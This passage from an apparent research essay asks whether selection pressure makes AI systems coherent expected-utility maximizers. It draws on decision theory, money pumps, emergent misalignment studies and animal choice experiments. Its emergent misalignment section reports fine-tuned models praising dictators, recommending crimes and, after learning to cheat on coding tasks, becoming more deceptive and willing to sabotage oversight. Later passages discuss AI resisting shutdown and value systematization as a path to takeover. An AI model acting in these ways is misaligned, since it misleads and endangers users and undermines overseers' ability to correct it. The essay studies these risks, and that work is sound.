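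Liu and colleagues also tried to predict these effects before training. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values was almost useless as a predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity in the model's internal activity when it applied the values did better, at 0.45. These values aren't the axioms of decision theory, but the result suggests that researchers need to measure whether capability and coherence go together, rather than assume they must because the ideas seem related.

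### Emergent misalignment

The best-known by-product in language models is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, then asked it questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that models trained this way praised dictators and recommended crimes. Answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48 preregistered questions. When Betley and colleagues presented the same sort of code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so insecure code alone doesn't explain it.

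Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also caused it. Training on good advice about the same subjects did not. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where the model was rewarded for wrong answers but never shown any. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, though they did become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

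The effect can be large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The model's score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Nadaf describes two explanations. In the first, the model treats bad code as evidence about the kind of author it should imitate, and a reckless author would give reckless answers on any subject. Training then selects for the reckless character, and the criminal advice is a by-product, as a heart's thumping is a by-product of its pumping. In the second, the weight changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

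To test these explanations, Nadaf found a few directions in a 14-billion-parameter model's internal activity that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Blocking those directions during training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. This supports the idea that a shared character exists before the narrow training begins. But blocking the reckless-speaker directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Nadaf's own training runs also did not reproduce the contrast between insecure code and the security-course version, since models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers at least as often.

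In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately created links of this kind. They wrote 1,000 documents about Ducky, a fictional character who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. A model trained on the documents did neither. They then trained it only to explain science in Ducky's style, and it began to urge users to let their friendships fade. Across three such characters and two models, the untrained behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, but it never appeared in models trained without the documents.

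The links also formed chains. A second set of documents described a character who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. After training on both sets and then on the duck style, the model recommended whisky in 64% of its answers, although no document connected whisky with ducks.

These experiments show that training can produce large changes that nobody rewarded, and that text describing two traits together is enough to link them. They concern harmful and eccentric behaviour, so they don't establish that coherence spreads in the same way.

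### Where by-product coherence could come from

The text that models learn from is one likely source of coherence. Most people rank a pay rise above a pay cut and a bruise above a broken leg, and they write accordingly. A model that predicts their writing well will reproduce those rankings. If the text also tends to portray clever people as consistent, training for cleverness might bring out consistency, just as training in Ducky's style brought out hostility to friendships. That link is speculative, but even without it, imitation should make a model about as coherent as the people it imitates.

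Coherence could also spread as a by-product of general capability. To choose consistently, a system has to recognize the same option in different words, keep track of amounts and do some arithmetic. Exam questions require the same skills, so training on them might improve choices between gambles. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that circular preferences were rarer in models with higher general ability, as this explanation predicts. However, more capable models usually imitate human text better too, so imitation could also explain the result.

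Training may also favor simple functions. Recording a separate yes-or-no answer for each of the 4,950 pairs of 100 options takes 4,950 bits, but recording a ranking of the options takes about 525. A network with a bias toward short descriptions would therefore tend to learn the ranking, which would give it transitive preferences even among options it had never compared.

The nearest evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier finding that models become misaligned in general more easily than on one topic alone. When they varied the schedule for training models on risky financial advice, no version learned the advice equally well while staying much better aligned elsewhere. But a solution that training reaches easily isn't necessarily simple, and a simple rule isn't necessarily coherent.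 For example, "always take the first option" is simpler than any ranking of the options, but a system that follows it will reverse its choice when someone swaps their order.

In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo describes a process within an agent by which it comes to treat its old values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. An assistant that has learned not to mislead patients and not to mislead investors might come to care about not misleading anyone. The broader value could settle cases where the old rules conflict or don't apply. Ngo considers this process the most plausible way for very general AI systems to acquire broad, misaligned goals that give them a reason to take over.

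Coherence can spread without anyone penalizing conflicts among an agent's values, but only if something makes the agent prefer a tidy set of values. People, for example, often live with conflicting rules and follow whichever feels stronger at the time. If training favored tidiness because it saved computation, the resulting coherence would be a by-product of saving computation.

A system can also become more coherent while it is running. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A model planning the taxi trip around San Francisco Bay this way might notice the wasted fares before the traveller set off, and its coherence would then come from checking the plan. The same model might approve each ride if it had to answer immediately, or if the requests arrived in separate conversations.

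### Incoherence can come along too

The same processes can make a system less coherent. A model might learn from three groups of equal size, each with consistent preferences. The first group ranks apples first, then bananas, then carrots. The second ranks bananas first, then carrots, then apples, and the third ranks carrots first, then apples, then bananas. Two of the three groups prefer apples to bananas, two prefer bananas to carrots, and two prefer carrots to apples. If the model always gives the most common answer, it will have circular preferences, even though everyone it learned from was coherent.

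Popular traits can have the same effect. Hahm and colleagues cite a finding that training a model to respond more warmly can make it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with whatever the user seems to want. A sycophantic travel assistant would approve all three taxi rides. If customers like warmth more than they dislike the occasional wasted fare, competition could spread both warmth and inconsistency.

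Emergent misalignment may be an example of a trait that spreads without making a model coherent. Zhang and colleagues stress that it affects some questions much more than others. In one comparison, harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99 depending on the question. A model that seems to care about human welfare on one question and much less on the next is hard to describe with a single plausible utility function, even though its training data were uniformly bad.

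### Why the origin matters

Even if advanced AI systems will be coherent whatever the cause, the cause matters when we want to know whether their coherence will last and how far it will extend. We can reasonably ignore the cause when we only want to know how a particular system will behave in familiar situations.

Suppose that new training methods change the covariance between capability and coherence from 0.6 to −0.2, while selection for capability stays at 0.5. If nothing selects for coherence directly, it will fall by 0.1 per generation instead of rising by 0.3. If there is also direct selection for coherence with a strength of 0.3, it will keep rising, by −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2. Someone who had only watched coherence rise under the old methods could not tell whether it would rise or fall under the new ones.

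The sources also lead us to expect coherence in different places.

| Source of coherence | Where to expect it | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection for coherence itself | Situations where inconsistency is costly | The costs disappear |
| Imitation of people | Subjects on which people are consistent | Training relies less on human text |
| General capability | Choices that the system can see are related | Developers find ways to raise capability that don't need the same skills |
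| A bias toward simple functions | New options that resemble familiar ones | Later training adds many exceptions |
| Value systematization | Anything the broader values cover | Training rewards keeping the narrower rules |
| Reasoning at run time | Choices the system has time to think through | Less time, memory or computing power |

Some by-products are easy to remove. Wang and colleagues eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code with only 200 examples of good behaviour. Others may last as long as the trait they accompany. When Nadaf prevented broad misalignment by blocking the shared directions, the model could no longer learn the narrow task. If coherence and capability share mechanisms in the same way, developers may be unable to remove coherence without making their systems less capable, even if it is only a by-product.

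A by-product can also become useful later, as the triangles at San Marco did for the mosaicists. Businesses might come to rely on AI purchasing agents that happen to value goods consistently, and stop buying the ones that don't. They would then be selecting for coherence, which could preserve it even if it no longer came with capability. The strength of that selection would depend on how much inconsistent agents cost their owners.

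## What does incoherence cost, and would selection remove it?

A money pump shows that an incoherent agent can lose money, but selection acts only on losses that actually happen. Bales argues that these losses are probably smaller than the pumps imply, and that full protection against them would require more resources than it is worth.

### Costs and benefits of coherence

Bales starts with institutions that have survived tough competition even though their way of making decisions is exploitable. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when each director's preferences are transitive, as in the earlier example of three groups ranking fruit. Democracies can also have circular preferences over time, if three successive governments prefer plan X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Bales infers that the resulting losses are small, or that voting has benefits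 that outweigh them.

It seems plausible that incoherence causes only small losses. If three directors each rank three plans at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6%, produce a circle of majority preferences. Even then, the board loses nothing unless someone keeps reopening the decision and the board pays for each change of mind. But a company with good products can survive a poor voting rule, so its survival doesn't show that the rule is harmless. Bales treats these examples as only suggestive.

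Bales also questions whether greater intelligence makes an agent more coherent. Some animals seem to satisfy the axioms more closely than people do, perhaps because an agent that notices more distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent.

The benefits of coherence depend on who could exploit incoherence. To profit from an AI system's circular preferences, other agents have to know about them, want to take advantage of them and have the means. If the preferences involve a rare mineral, for example, only someone who has the mineral can exploit them. Bales notes, however, that ordinary events can lead an agent around a circle without any exploiter, as happened to the traveller in the taxis, and that an adversary who obtained an AI system's code might find weaknesses that would be hard to find in a person. Copying makes this second problem worse. If a company runs a million copies of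 one purchasing agent, a trader who works out the preferences of one copy can exploit them all.

Coherence also protects an agent less than it might seem to. Employers exploit workers through economic power, fraudsters lie, well-informed investors profit from badly informed ones, and governments threaten force. These methods all work against an agent that satisfies every axiom, so someone determined to take an AI system's money can try one of them if the system has no circular preferences to exploit. Bales concludes that coherence has less value than the money pumps imply, but still has some, since not every would-be exploiter will have an alternative.

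Bales then lists three drawbacks. One is that developers who spend time removing inconsistent preferences could have spent it making the system better at finance, which might protect its money more effectively. Bales accepts that with enough optimization they could do both.

Maximizing expected utility also takes computation. An agent that considers 30 yes-or-no facts about the world has to distinguish 2³⁰ states, or about a billion. Considering only ten facts reduces that to 1,024 and makes expected utilities easy to calculate, but the agent then ignores twenty facts that might matter. Some researchers argue that this difficulty also affects agents that only act as if they maximize expected utility, because something inside them still has to produce the right choices. Like Omohundro, Bales thinks good approximations are still possible.

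The remaining cost arises when AI systems build their successors. A system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could build a successor that prefers A to C instead. That successor would pay to get A rather than C, which is paying for something worse by the original system's preferences. The original system might therefore keep the circular preferences in its successor. This assumes that its preferences apply to outcomes regardless of which system gets them.

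Bales therefore concludes only that AI systems will face some pressure to avoid exploitation, mainly in common or risky situations.

This is close to Arbital's position, which also allows for incoherence that is small, hard to predict or expensive to fix. Both views are compatible with an odd preference about a mineral nobody trades. They could differ on flaws that do little harm each time but come up often. If a flaw makes a system fail one extra task in a thousand, and the system handles a billion tasks a year, it causes a million extra failures a year. Fixing it could be well worth the money if someone finds it.

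### Flaws too small to see

Developers usually compare models by giving them a set of test tasks and counting successes. The result depends partly on luck, and its standard error measures how much. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for tasks that a model either passes or fails. If a model passes a fraction *p* of *n* independent tasks, then

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

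For a model that passes 80% of 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. If an inconsistency in the model's preferences lowers its success rate by 0.1 percentage points, the loss is about one-eighteenth of the standard error, which is too small to detect from the test score.

To detect the flaw, a developer might test two models, one with it and one without, on separate sets of tasks. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/*n*). For a difference of 0.1 point to equal two standard errors, each model needs

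*n* = 0.32/0.0005² = 1,280,000 tasks

Even this many tasks would reveal the flaw only about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to enlarge it. Detecting the flaw 80% of the time would take about twice as many tasks. Similarly, natural selection fails to pick out a small advantage in a small population.

Testing both models on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because an unusually hard task lowers both scores and its effect on the difference partly cancels out. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), Sida Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between two models on the same tasks is usually about the same as the variance of one model's score. The difference would have twice that variance if the models were tested independently, so pairing cuts the requirement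 to about 640,000 tasks.

Repeating each task also helps, because a language model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. In one case, Wang used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, to compare two training runs that began from the same model. The noise from varying answers was about six times as large as the noise from the choice of tasks. Averaging each run's results over five successive saved versions of the model raised the measured difference between the runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. The table applies these findings to the model that passes 80% of its tasks.

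| How the developer compares two models | Smallest difference equal to two standard errors, with 500 tasks | Tasks needed for a difference of 0.1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks, one attempt at each | 5.1 points | 1,280,000 |
| The same tasks, one attempt at each | 3.6 points | 640,000 |
| The same tasks, 36 attempts at each | 0.8 points | 35,000 |

The last row assumes that the two models are as closely related as the ones in Wang's comparison. The developer would have less work writing tasks, but each model would still have to make more than 1.2 million attempts.

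In practice, the figures may be worse. Test questions often come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

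Perhaps selection could remove many small flaws together without detecting any of them separately. Suppose that there are 100 possible flaws, each costing 0.1 point, and that each candidate model has a 50% chance of having each one. An average candidate then has 50 flaws, which cost it 5 points in total. But most candidates have nearly the same number, so their true success rates have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. If a developer tests ten candidates on 500 separate tasks each and keeps the highest scorer, the winner's true success rate will exceed the average by about

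1.54 × 0.5²/√(0.5² + 1.8²) = 0.2 points

where 1.54 is again the average lead of the best of ten, in standard deviations. The developer has removed about two flaws out of 50. Testing all ten on the same tasks would remove about three. Many rounds of selection could remove most of the flaws, but only if each generation of models inherits the winner's improvements and new training methods don't bring new flaws.

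Gradient training, if it runs long enough, can correct flaws that a 500-task test would never show, because it doesn't have to identify a winner. Each attempt changes the weights slightly, and if a flaw tends to lower the reward, those changes will on average push against it. Over *T* attempts, the consistent push grows in proportion to *T*, while the random pushes partly cancel and grow only in proportion to √*T*. If the only feedback is pass or fail, though, a flaw that lowers the score by 0.1 point will take a million or more attempts to stand out from the noise. Predicting text provides much more information per example, because the training program can calculate the error for every word.

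How the loss is spread across tasks also matters. A flaw could lower a model's score by 0.1 point by making every task slightly harder, or by causing certain failure on one task in 800 that the model would otherwise pass 80% of the time. In the second case, a random test of 500 tasks has about a 53% chance of including none of the affected tasks. But a developer who suspected the flaw could write ten such tasks and see the model fail them all. A model without the flaw would fail all ten about once in ten million tests.

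An adversary can run the same search to make money. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) warns that if a model's choices go in a circle, a counterparty can repeatedly take money from the person the model acts for. In ordinary use, the circle might come up once a year and lose that person a cent, but a hostile trader could trigger it 100,000 times in an afternoon and take $1,000. The average loss on a standard test is therefore a poor guide to what a flaw would cost in a market with such traders. The attack also makes the flaw obvious to the victim, who then has a strong reason to fix it. Adversaries can create strong pressure to remove the weaknesses they find, but the rest may go unnoticed.

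### Can an agent with incomplete preferences avoid losses?

Contrary to the assumption so far, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that an agent can be safe from money pumps without satisfying completeness, the coherence axiom that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

Bradley's *Pick the sugar* describes someone who can't compare a scuba diving holiday with a safari. Thornley points to a test of whether this person is indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two options should prefer either one once it is slightly improved. A person who still can't choose after the safari company adds a $10 voucher has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. If A is the safari with the voucher, A− is the safari without it, and B is the scuba holiday, this person prefers A to A− but has no preference between A and B, or between A− and B.

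No utility function over the three holidays fits these preferences. The person is willing to choose either A or B, so the two must have equal utility, and so must A− and B. A and A− would then be equal as well, but the person always chooses A over A−.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such cases. The person holds A and can swap it for B. Having no preference between them, the person may accept. The person may then also accept an offer to swap B for A−. Accepting both trades is a dominated strategy, because it leaves the person with the safari but no voucher, when refusing both would have left them with the safari and the voucher.

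Thornley observes that nothing forces the person to make both trades, and proposes a rule that prevents the loss by having the person never choose an option they consider worse than one they turned down earlier. The person gave up A for B, and A− is worse than A, so the person refuses A− and keeps B, the scuba holiday. Refusing A− doesn't go against any preference, because the person never preferred A− to B.

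The rule works in longer sequences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can reason backward from later choices to earlier ones. Such an agent would never reach a point where every remaining option was worse than one it had turned down, because it would have foreseen this and taken the better option. Without foresight, the rule can conflict with the agent's preferences. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. They choose C over A, then get an unexpected offer to swap C for B for one cent. The rule forbids the swap because they turned down A, which they prefer to B, but they also prefer B to C. If they take B anyway, they may later pay another cent to swap B for A, which leaves them two cents poorer than if they had chosen A at the start. Thornley acknowledges that advanced AI systems may not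 know their future trades, and that this gives some reason to expect them to have transitive preferences.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* formally proves that an agent following a similar rule will avoid both the losses its preferences would force on it and those they would merely allow, provided it works backward from later choices. This holds even when the agent is uncertain how events will turn out. Under this rule, the agent considers whole plans, discards any that are worse than another plan, and breaks ties by avoiding any plan that was worse than one available earlier. The proof doesn't apply to every reasonable-looking rule. An agent that works backward using a simpler version, with no memory of earlier plans, can still end up worse off than it needed to be.

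### The dispute over coherence theorems

Thornley concluded more broadly that there are no coherence theorems of the kind writers on AI risk had described. The usual representation theorem connects the axioms to expected utility but does not involve dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem shows, roughly, that an agent avoids dominated policies only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. According to Thornley, the most careful money-pump arguments for the other axioms, in a 2022 book by Johan Gustafsson, also assume completeness.

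Yudkowsky objected that someone with no preference between two goods has no reason to refuse a swap, so a trader can arrange swaps in whichever direction completes a losing cycle. He argued that this, combined with the Complete Class Theorem, gives at least one coherence theorem. He also compared Thornley's argument to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. In his view, Thornley would have to describe a powerful agent that is incoherent but never follows a dominated strategy, and explain what it does.

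Thornley answered that a rock is a poor comparison, because we can describe it as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete. The agent with A, A− and B has real preferences, and we can imagine it as powerful as we like. It will refuse the trader's second swap because of what it turned down earlier. Thornley also noted that a money pump based on circular trades rules out only circular preferences, while the representation theorem requires full transitivity.

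Thornley seems right that a sure loss doesn't follow from incomplete preferences alone. Yudkowsky's trader succeeds only if the agent treats each swap separately, and a capable agent could remember the earlier ones. The request for a concrete description was still fair, and the holidays can provide one. Two agents with the same preferences and the same options can behave differently because their histories differ. If both hold B and are offered A−, the agent that began with A and gave it up will refuse, while the agent that never had the chance to choose A may accept.

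Another challenge came from johnswentworth, who once saw nothing wrong with an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, anchovy or mushroom, and never trades one for the other. In *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell, johnswentworth withdrew this view and argued that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy. In the holiday example, an agent that refuses every swap between options it can't compare might start with A− (a safari without a voucher), refuse to trade it for B, and so miss the chance to trade B for A (the safari with a voucher). Thornley replied that this is a problem only for short-sighted agents, because one that plans ahead will see that the two trades together lead from A− to A, and accept both.

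Bales suspects that the completeness argument still works for the more limited purpose of modelling behaviour, though Bales doesn't defend this in detail. Thornley asks whether an AI system will really decide by maximizing expected utility, while Bales asks only whether we can describe its choices that way. Once the agent has given up A for B, it refuses A−, just as it would if it ranked B above A. An observer who sees only this sequence can describe the agent as a maximizer, and may predict its later choices correctly. But the description doesn't help predict the first choice, because an agent that starts again with A may keep it, and the observer will then need a different utility function.

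*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* makes a similar point with a hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we can't conclude that it prefers hay to water. The paper also proves that if no new options appear, an agent that doesn't know which choices lie ahead will never be so restricted by its past choices that it acts as if its preferences were complete. If new options do appear, the number of options the agent can't compare permanently limits how far this restriction can go.

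### Other ways to stop losing money

Even if both kinds of agent can avoid losses, selection might produce one more easily than the other. An agent with a complete ranking can compare any two options without remembering earlier offers, but an agent following Thornley's rule has to remember what it has turned down. An assistant that turned down the safari with the voucher on Monday, and starts Tuesday's conversation with no record of it, could accept the safari without the voucher. Selection might therefore favor complete preferences in systems with poor memories. But a complete ranking has to cover every option the system might face, and most models learn from the writing of people, who often can't say which of two very different things they prefer.

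Designers may also want AI systems to have gaps in their preferences. Thornley has proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they will not resist being shut down. If a system were indifferent between shutting down now and working for longer, a small reward for continuing would be enough to make it resist. With a preferential gap, the small reward need not make a difference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for building AI systems with incomplete preferences. Designers who adopted these proposals would be selecting against completeness, one of the coherence axioms, whereas Omohundro expected designers to push systems toward coherence.

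There are cruder ways to avoid a loss. If the traveller in Berkeley had limited herself to $50 for taxis, she would have gone to San Francisco and stopped. Her preferences would still be circular, but she would have lost nothing by her own standards, because she prefers San Francisco to Berkeley and was willing to pay the fare. A board can bar members from reopening a decision for a year. A company whose purchasing agent keeps buying and selling the same goods can limit repeat trades, require a person to approve them, or stop dealing with the trader who profits.

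The land snails of the Bahamas are a similar case, since they build much the same shell by several developmental routes. Selection against wasting money may likewise produce AI systems that rarely waste it, but for different reasons. Some might rank everything consistently, some might remember what they have turned down, and some might have owners who limit their spending. The difference will show when conditions change. For example, the traveller who was limited by her taxi budget can go all the way around the bay again if it rises to $150.

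## Has selection made animals, people and markets coherent?

Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to remove harmful mistakes from how animals choose food. Gray jays, relatives of crows that live in North America's northern forests, store food for the winter. In Algonquin Park, Ontario, a biologist offered twelve wild jays pairs of wire-mesh tubes with raisins inside. Each tube held one raisin 28 cm from the entrance, two raisins 42 cm in, or three raisins 56 cm in. The birds presumably felt less safe the farther they had to hop. Each bird made 50 choices between each pair of options.

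All twelve jays preferred one raisin to two (in 71% of choices on average) and two raisins to three (in 82%). If their preferences were transitive, they would also have preferred one raisin to three, but they took the single raisin in only 48% of those choices. Five jays took the three raisins more often than the one, which made their preferences circular. After a correction for the number of tests, none of these five preferences was strong enough to rule out chance, so the experiment is better evidence that the jays lacked a preference for one raisin over three than that any of them preferred three.

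Jays would show this pattern if they followed a simple rule of taking the nearer food unless the farther pile is much bigger. One extra raisin is not worth the longer hop, but two are. If jays use such a rule because it usually works, the intransitivity is a by-product of the rule. There would have been little selection against it, since jays in the forest don't face repeated swaps that exploit it.

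Jays also violate a different requirement of a fixed ranking. In *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, Shafir, Waite and Smith found that adding a third option changed how strongly honeybees and jays preferred one of the original two.

### Animals that choose consistently

Some other animals choose more consistently. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, gave male fruit flies a choice between females from different inbred strains. The males' preferences ranked ten strains in a single order, with no cycles. If a coin flip had decided each of the 45 comparisons, the chance of such an order would have been about one in ten million. The males' choices also gave them more offspring.

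This is probably the best case for selection among the animal studies, but selection need not have favored transitivity itself. A male that scores females by signs of fertility can't have circular preferences among them, so selection for finding fertile mates would have produced transitive preferences as a by-product. An AI system that learns to predict a single score could become consistent in the same way, at least when it chooses by that score.

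*Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* reports no violations of transitivity when mice chose between drinks that differed in volume or in the probability of a reward. These were fairly easy tests, because a mouse that prefers more to less will pass. The jays had to weigh food against distance, and circular preferences arise more easily when an animal has to combine two things it cares about.

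The nematode *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, made consistent choices in one experiment and circular ones in another, though the first was the harder test. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* points out that choices between pairs of items don't involve amounts, so they can't show whether an animal consistently prefers more of a good thing. Its experiments varied the amounts as well, and the worms still chose as if they were maximizing utility. But *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that worms preferred the smell of trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers traced these circular preferences to the way one smell alters the response to another inside single sensory neurons. They also ruled out that each worm was consistent and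 only the group's average was circular.

The researchers had to try various doses to find a combination that reliably produced this circle. That makes the two results easier to reconcile, since worms eat bacteria all the time and may never meet those three smells at those strengths. An adversary looking for weaknesses in an AI system would search in much the same way.

According to *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, monkeys chose between foods more consistently when they were hungry, and one monkey's preferences formed several cycles when she was full. Mistakes about food harm a hungry animal more, so selection may have favored taking more care when hungry. But hunger might just strengthen the monkeys' preferences, which would make random errors less common even if they took no more care.

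### When choosing in a circle pays

Some choices that look circular are the best ones available. John McNamara, Peter Trimmer and Alasdair Houston showed in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) that an animal which maximizes its rate of food gain can violate transitivity. The foods in front of it are a clue to what it will find next, and so to how much its time is worth.

Suppose a beetle provides 10 units of energy and takes one minute to eat, a nut provides 18 units and takes three minutes, and a clam provides 26 units and takes five. Where nuts are always within reach, an animal can get 6 units a minute by eating them. It should eat any beetle it finds there, because a beetle provides 10 units in a minute, but it should ignore clams, because five minutes of eating nuts provides 30 units and a clam provides only 26.

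Where there are no nuts, the animal has to search for ten minutes after every meal before it finds a beetle and a clam together, and it can eat only one of them. Choosing the beetle every time yields 10 units in eleven minutes, or 0.9 a minute. Choosing the clam yields 26 units in fifteen minutes, or 1.7 a minute. The animal should therefore prefer beetles to nuts, nuts to clams, and clams to beetles. An animal that followed any fixed ranking of the three foods would get less food in at least one of these places.

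An option can also affect an animal's choice without being chosen. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed that an available food can act as insurance against a run of bad luck. An animal with a reliable meal nearby can safely try for a riskier one, but might avoid the risk if the reliable meal were gone. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* adds that the value of an option depends on the chooser's condition, so an experiment that changes how hungry the animals are can make consistent animals look irrational.

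The economist Herbert Gintis told Nature News in *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) that the 2014 result was unsurprising, because the animal has more than three options. A clam where nuts are plentiful is a different option from a clam where nuts are scarce. Gintis is right that the animal has a utility function over these more specific options, and it loses nothing by its own standards. But an observer who knew only that selection had made the animal efficient could not have predicted how it would rank the three foods, or whether its ranking would be fixed.

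Selection in these models acts on food intake, and the apparent incoherence is a by-product of getting food successfully. The models do not cover every case. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, also allow for decisions that really are bad, as side effects of rules that perform well overall. The jays' choices fit either explanation. An AI assistant that can do only one job at a time has the same problem as the animal with the clam, because taking a long job means missing more when better work is likely to arrive soon. Across a busy week and a quiet one, it could choose job A over B, B over C, and C over A, and still be earning as much as possible for its owner.

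### Risks that a whole population shares

The economist Arthur Robson concluded in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (1996) that the attitude to risk natural selection would favor depends on whether each animal takes its own risks or the whole population shares the same risks.

*Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (Okasha 2011) illustrates the difference with two types of animal. The cautious type always has 5 offspring. The gambling type has 9 or 1, with equal chances, so its average is also 5. If each gambler's luck is independent of the others', as it may be when the danger is a predator, then in a large population about half the gamblers will have 9 offspring and half will have 1. The gambling type therefore multiplies by about 5 each generation, as the cautious type does, and selection favors neither.

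If the danger is a harsh winter, all the gamblers have 9 offspring in a good year and 1 in a bad year. Over one good year and one bad year, the gamblers multiply by 9 × 1 = 9 and the cautious animals by 5 × 5 = 25. The gamblers' long-run growth per generation is the geometric mean, √(9 × 1) = 3, although their arithmetic mean is still 5. After ten good years and ten bad ones, the cautious type will have grown (5/3)²⁰, or about 27,000, times as much as the gamblers.

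Expected utility theory can account for both cases. When risks are independent, selection favors animals that act as if their utility were the number of offspring they have. When all risk is shared, it favors animals that act as if their utility were the logarithm of that number, like the successful gambler who stakes a fifth of their wealth on each toss of a biased coin. Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, offers a proof that a population with logarithmic utility will almost certainly come to dominate populations with any other preference. Okasha points out that this holds only when all risk is shared.

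Selection can favor the worse-looking gamble when animals face both shared and independent risks. Robson compares a shared gamble on 9 or 1 offspring with an independent gamble on 8.5 or 1, both at even odds. An animal that cares only about its own offspring should choose the first, because the odds and the bad outcome are the same and the good outcome is better. But animals that choose the second multiply faster, by (8.5 + 1)/2 = 4.75 per generation against 3 for the first. After five good years and five bad ones, their population will have grown about a hundred times as much.

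The general rule is that selection favors the type with the highest value of

Σₛ *p*ₛ ln *r*ₛ

where *p*ₛ is the probability of a kind of year *s*, and *r*ₛ is the average number of offspring that animals of that type have in such a year. Independent luck averages out inside *r*ₛ, but shared luck does not. The rule therefore gives different values to gambles that look identical to the animal taking them. A 50% chance of 9 offspring and a 50% chance of 1 is worth ln 5 if the risk is independent and ln 3 if it is shared. No utility function that depends only on an animal's own offspring can reproduce that difference.

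Shared risk can also make random choice worthwhile. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, describes animals whose fur either turns white in autumn or stays dark. Snowy and clear winters are equally likely. In the extreme case, white animals die in every clear winter and dark animals in every snowy one, so both types eventually die out. A type whose members each turn white with probability one half keeps half its members every winter. An expected-utility maximizer who found white and dark equally good would never strictly prefer a coin toss between them, because the expected utility of the toss is the average of the two.

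In another of Robson's examples, squirrels that store enough nuts for a long winter have a 50% chance of surviving the autumn, because gathering is dangerous. Squirrels that store only enough for a short winter have a 75% chance, but all of them die if the winter is long. If one winter in a hundred is long, the fastest-growing type prepares for it with a probability of only 3%. In any particular autumn, nearly all of these squirrels are unprepared for a long winter, which is certain to come eventually, yet their type outgrows one that always prepares.

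Okasha reports an argument by Philip Curry, based on work by Alan Grafen, that expected utility can be kept if utility depends on how many offspring an animal has relative to the population's average. Having 5 offspring is a great success in a year when others have 1 and a poor result when others have 9. An animal that maximized the expected value of this relative number would make the choices that selection favors. But it would have to know how the rest of the population was doing, and Okasha thinks this ability would be very hard to evolve in most animals. He therefore considers it plausible that evolution will tend to produce animals that violate expected utility theory.

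Rats violate the independence axiom in roughly the same way as people, and Okasha suggests that the two patterns share an evolutionary origin. Even if they do, selection need not have favored the violations, because attitudes to risk can come from the limits of memory. Robson describes a theory by Juan Reboreda and Alex Kacelnik in which animals remember larger amounts less precisely. Suppose an animal remembers a certain reward of 2 as anything from 1 to 3, a reward of 4 as anything from 2 to 6, and a reward of 0 exactly. If it compares one random memory of the certain reward with one random memory of a gamble on 0 or 4, the certain reward will seem better 53% of the time. The animal will look slightly averse to risk, even though both options are worth 2 on average and selection never favored caution.

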